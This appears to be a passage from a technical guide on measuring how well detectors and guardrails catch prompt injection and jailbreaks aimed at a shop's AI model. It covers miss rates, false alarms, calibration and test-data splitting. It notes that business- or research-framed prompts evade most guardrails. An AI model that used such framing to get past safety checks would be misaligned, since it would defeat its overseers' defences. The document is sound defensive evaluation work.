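In recent tests, large models used as detectors had to give reasons rather than quotations. In the full system from Thota and colleagues, one model assesses the request, another assesses the reply, and a third decides. This system wrongly flagged 6% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 14% for a single model. Their tests also cover "phishing", but they use the word for requests that the model write scams, which the five labels exclude.

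| Detector | Input | Cost per item | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | The text | Almost none | Weakest of five defences in Jaiswal and colleagues |
| Embeddings and a random forest | Up to 1,536 numbers representing the text | One embedding, plus a quick calculation | AUC 0.764 in Ayub and Majumdar |
| Largest Opir model | The text and a list of labels | 26 ms | Macro F1 0.80 for safe or unsafe; accuracy 0.54 for categories |
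| Large model that gives reasons | Definitions, request and reply | 1.1–2.8 seconds and 690–1,740 tokens | F1 0.93 for injection with the full system in Thota and colleagues |

These results come from different test sets, so the table can't show which detector is best.

### Current detectors on the same examples

*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compares four current detectors on the same 47,611 examples. Two were versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. The third was Jev, a commercial model trained to return probabilities for decisions, and the fourth was GPT-5.5, which gave a probability, a decision and a short reason.

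| Detector | Attacks missed | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, small | 91% | 14% | 0.9% | 46 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, large | 93% | 10% | 1.2% | 44 ms |
| Jev | 65% | 5% | 12.5% | 191 ms |
| GPT-5.5 | 17% | 13% | 8.4% | 3,890 ms |

The first two columns use each detector's default threshold of 0.5. For the third, Lan and colleagues used the threshold at which each detector would flag only 1% of harmless texts. At that threshold, every detector missed most attacks.

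About 86% of the attacks came from one dataset of indirect injections, so the results depend heavily on that dataset. Other tests give very different results. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, the best models of the same general type as Jev caught 96% to 99% of attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate. That test used only 150 attacks, taken from Tensor Trust, an online game in which people try to break one another's prompts.

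*LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine detectors on long documents. In an email task, Prompt Guard 2 missed no attacks but flagged 95% of the harmless inputs, almost the reverse of its behaviour in the larger test. Two of the nine detectors flagged every input and two flagged none. A shop therefore can't choose a detector from one published score, even a recent one.

The reject rule depends on accurate probabilities, but Lan and colleagues found that when the larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed an attack, it had given it on average about a 1% probability of being one, so most missed attacks would never reach a human reviewer.

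Developers can make the scores less extreme with temperature scaling:

p = σ(z/T)

Here z is the detector's raw score, σ converts it to a probability, and T is a number chosen on separate data. A T above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5. This raised the average probability for the missed attacks to 29%, but it can't change how messages rank, so an attack that ranked below harmless messages still does.

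When Lan and colleagues passed the least certain cases to GPT-5.5 for review, they had to pass on about 92% of all inputs before the system missed no more than 1% of attacks. The system then flagged over 40% of harmless texts, partly because they had set GPT-5.5's threshold so cautiously that it flagged nearly every harmless text in the data used to choose that threshold. Still, the shop should have people check a random sample of confident "no" answers as well as the doubtful cases.

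### When most messages are harmless

Real traffic contains far fewer attacks than most test sets. If the shop receives 1,000,000 messages and 1,000 are attacks, a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless messages | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

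Precision is 950/10,940, or about 9%, so more than nine out of ten alarms are false. Analysts would need 1,094 hours to review all the alarms at six minutes each. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%.

Running a second detector on the flagged messages can raise precision. The full system from Thota and colleagues caught 92% of attacks and flagged 6% of harmless requests in their tests. If it did equally well on the 10,940 flagged messages, it would keep about 872 attacks and 619 false alarms, raising precision to about 58%. That estimate is probably optimistic, since harmless messages flagged by the first detector are more likely than average to be flagged by the second. At 2.8 seconds per message, checking the flagged messages would take about 8.5 hours, compared with about 32 days for the full million. The second detector also can't recover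 the 50 attacks that the first one missed.

### Why scores fall on new attacks

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten guardrails, which are models that check requests to an assistant or its replies. The 1,445 test prompts included jailbreaks, harmful requests and some injections; 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Young reports detection rates of 54% to 91% on the public benchmarks and 3% to 50% on the new categories. The most accurate guardrail overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

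Some of the drop in accuracy comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the new ones were. A guardrail that approved everything would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. The mix doesn't explain the drop for Qwen3Guard-8B, because the published totals imply that it caught about 90% of the public attacks but only about a third of the new ones.

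The new set was also small, and Young acknowledges that it may favour styles of attack expected to succeed. Some of its prompts are debatable. One asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and many labellers would call that question harmless.

The remaining gap has two likely explanations. The guardrails may have seen the public prompts, or very similar ones, in training. The new prompts also used different wording, often presenting the request as ordinary business or research, and the guardrails got 97% of the business-framed prompts wrong. Young couldn't separate the two explanations, but later studies provide some evidence for each.

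Exact copies of test items in the training data may account for only a little of a classifier's test score. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports finding test items in its training data. Removing the affected category from one test lowered recall from 0.806 to 0.784.

A detector can also learn the style of a collection without seeing the test items. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on the internal activity of language models, using texts from 18 collections. AUC was 0.996 when the training and test texts came from the same collections, but 0.912 when each test collection was left out of training. Another classifier correctly identified a text's collection 96.6% of the time. Several collections contained only attacks or only harmless texts, so a classifier could label those texts correctly by recognising the collection.

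The camping shop could easily make this mistake by taking its attack examples from a hacking competition and its harmless ones from its own chat logs. A detector trained on them could score very well by learning to label messages that mention tents as harmless.

Unfamiliar harmless text can also cause false alarms. Shire and Kim found that a detector with an F1 above 0.98 on familiar data flagged about a third of harmless prompts about security from outside collections. Adding harmless lookalikes of attacks to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on lookalikes written for the benchmark, but many remained on the outside prompts.

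No threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the harmless lookalikes. At its best, a simple classifier based on word counts flagged 24% of the outside prompts, about the same as two fine-tuned models, which flagged 23% and 28%. The fine-tuned models may be better at other things, but a bigger model doesn't automatically fix this problem.

Attackers can also change their wording in response to whatever a detector blocks, so its score on a fixed test set is usually optimistic.

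### Results for each label

A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still fail on most labels. In this invented test of 10,000 sessions, each session has exactly one correct label. The rows show the correct labels, and the columns show the labels the classifier assigned.

| | Harmless | Injection | Social engineering | Credential fishing | Scraping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 9,640 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9,700 |
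| Injection | 10 | 185 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 200 |
| Social engineering | 24 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Credential fishing | 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 30 |
| Scraping | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 30 |

In this confusion matrix, the classifier is right 9,847 times, an accuracy of 98.5%, but a program that labeled everything harmless would have an accuracy of 97%. The classifier's recall is 92.5% for injection, 40% for credential fishing, 20% for social engineering and 7% for scraping.

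The matrix also helps identify what to fix. The classifier labelled most of the missed credential fishing cases as injection, so an analyst would still see them, but the person who can revoke a key might not. It labelled most social engineering as harmless, which suggests it needs access to the shop's records. For scraping, it needs features from groups of accounts, and more example messages would probably not help.

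Because most sessions in a multi-label scheme need more than one comparison, the shop can make a two-by-two table for each label, showing correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct passes. It can also list the pairs of labels that the classifier confuses most often. Precision will be higher in a test set with many attacks than in live traffic, so the shop should recalculate it using the share of attacks in its live traffic.

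Disagreement between analysts also limits how much these figures can mean, since the "right answers" are themselves labels that someone assigned.

### Splitting the test data

The shop needs separate data for training, for choosing thresholds and for the final test. It should divide the messages in three different ways and report each result separately, because a random split alone will put near-copies of the same attack in more than one set.

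- **By source.** Leave a whole dataset, website or group of connected accounts out of training. In Fomin's tests, this lowered accuracy by between 1 and 25 percentage points, depending on the dataset.
- **By date.** Train on events up to the end of June and test on those from July. The features must also use only what the shop knew at the time. A list of hostile pages compiled in August would give away the answers.
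- **By attack family.** Keep every variation of an attack together. Shire and Kim put all paraphrases and disguised versions of a prompt in the same part of the data. The shop can then leave out a whole family, as in the earlier experiments on unseen jailbreaks.

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) adds a precaution for assistants that search for products. It keeps each search query in only one part of the data, so that a detector can't learn which products the attackers targeted.

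The test also needs several kinds of text. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses separate public datasets for direct injections, indirect injections, jailbreaks, and harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. The shop could add its own customers' messages, particularly ones that are hard to classify, such as quoted news stories and password reset requests.

Small samples can't establish a low false-alarm rate. *PVDetector* (2026) uses 100 harmless queries to set a threshold with at most 1% false alarms, which allows only one false alarm in the sample. Even if a detector flags none of 150 harmless messages, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.4%, or about 24,000 false alarms per million harmless messages. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the shop would need to test about 3,700 harmless messages without a false alarm.

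The shop needs to recheck its thresholds whenever it retrains a detector. Shire and Kim trained the same model five times, changing only the random starting point, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. The shop can run each new version silently alongside the old one for a few weeks before letting it block anything. Analysts would then label the cases where the two versions give different results, plus a random sample of the rest.
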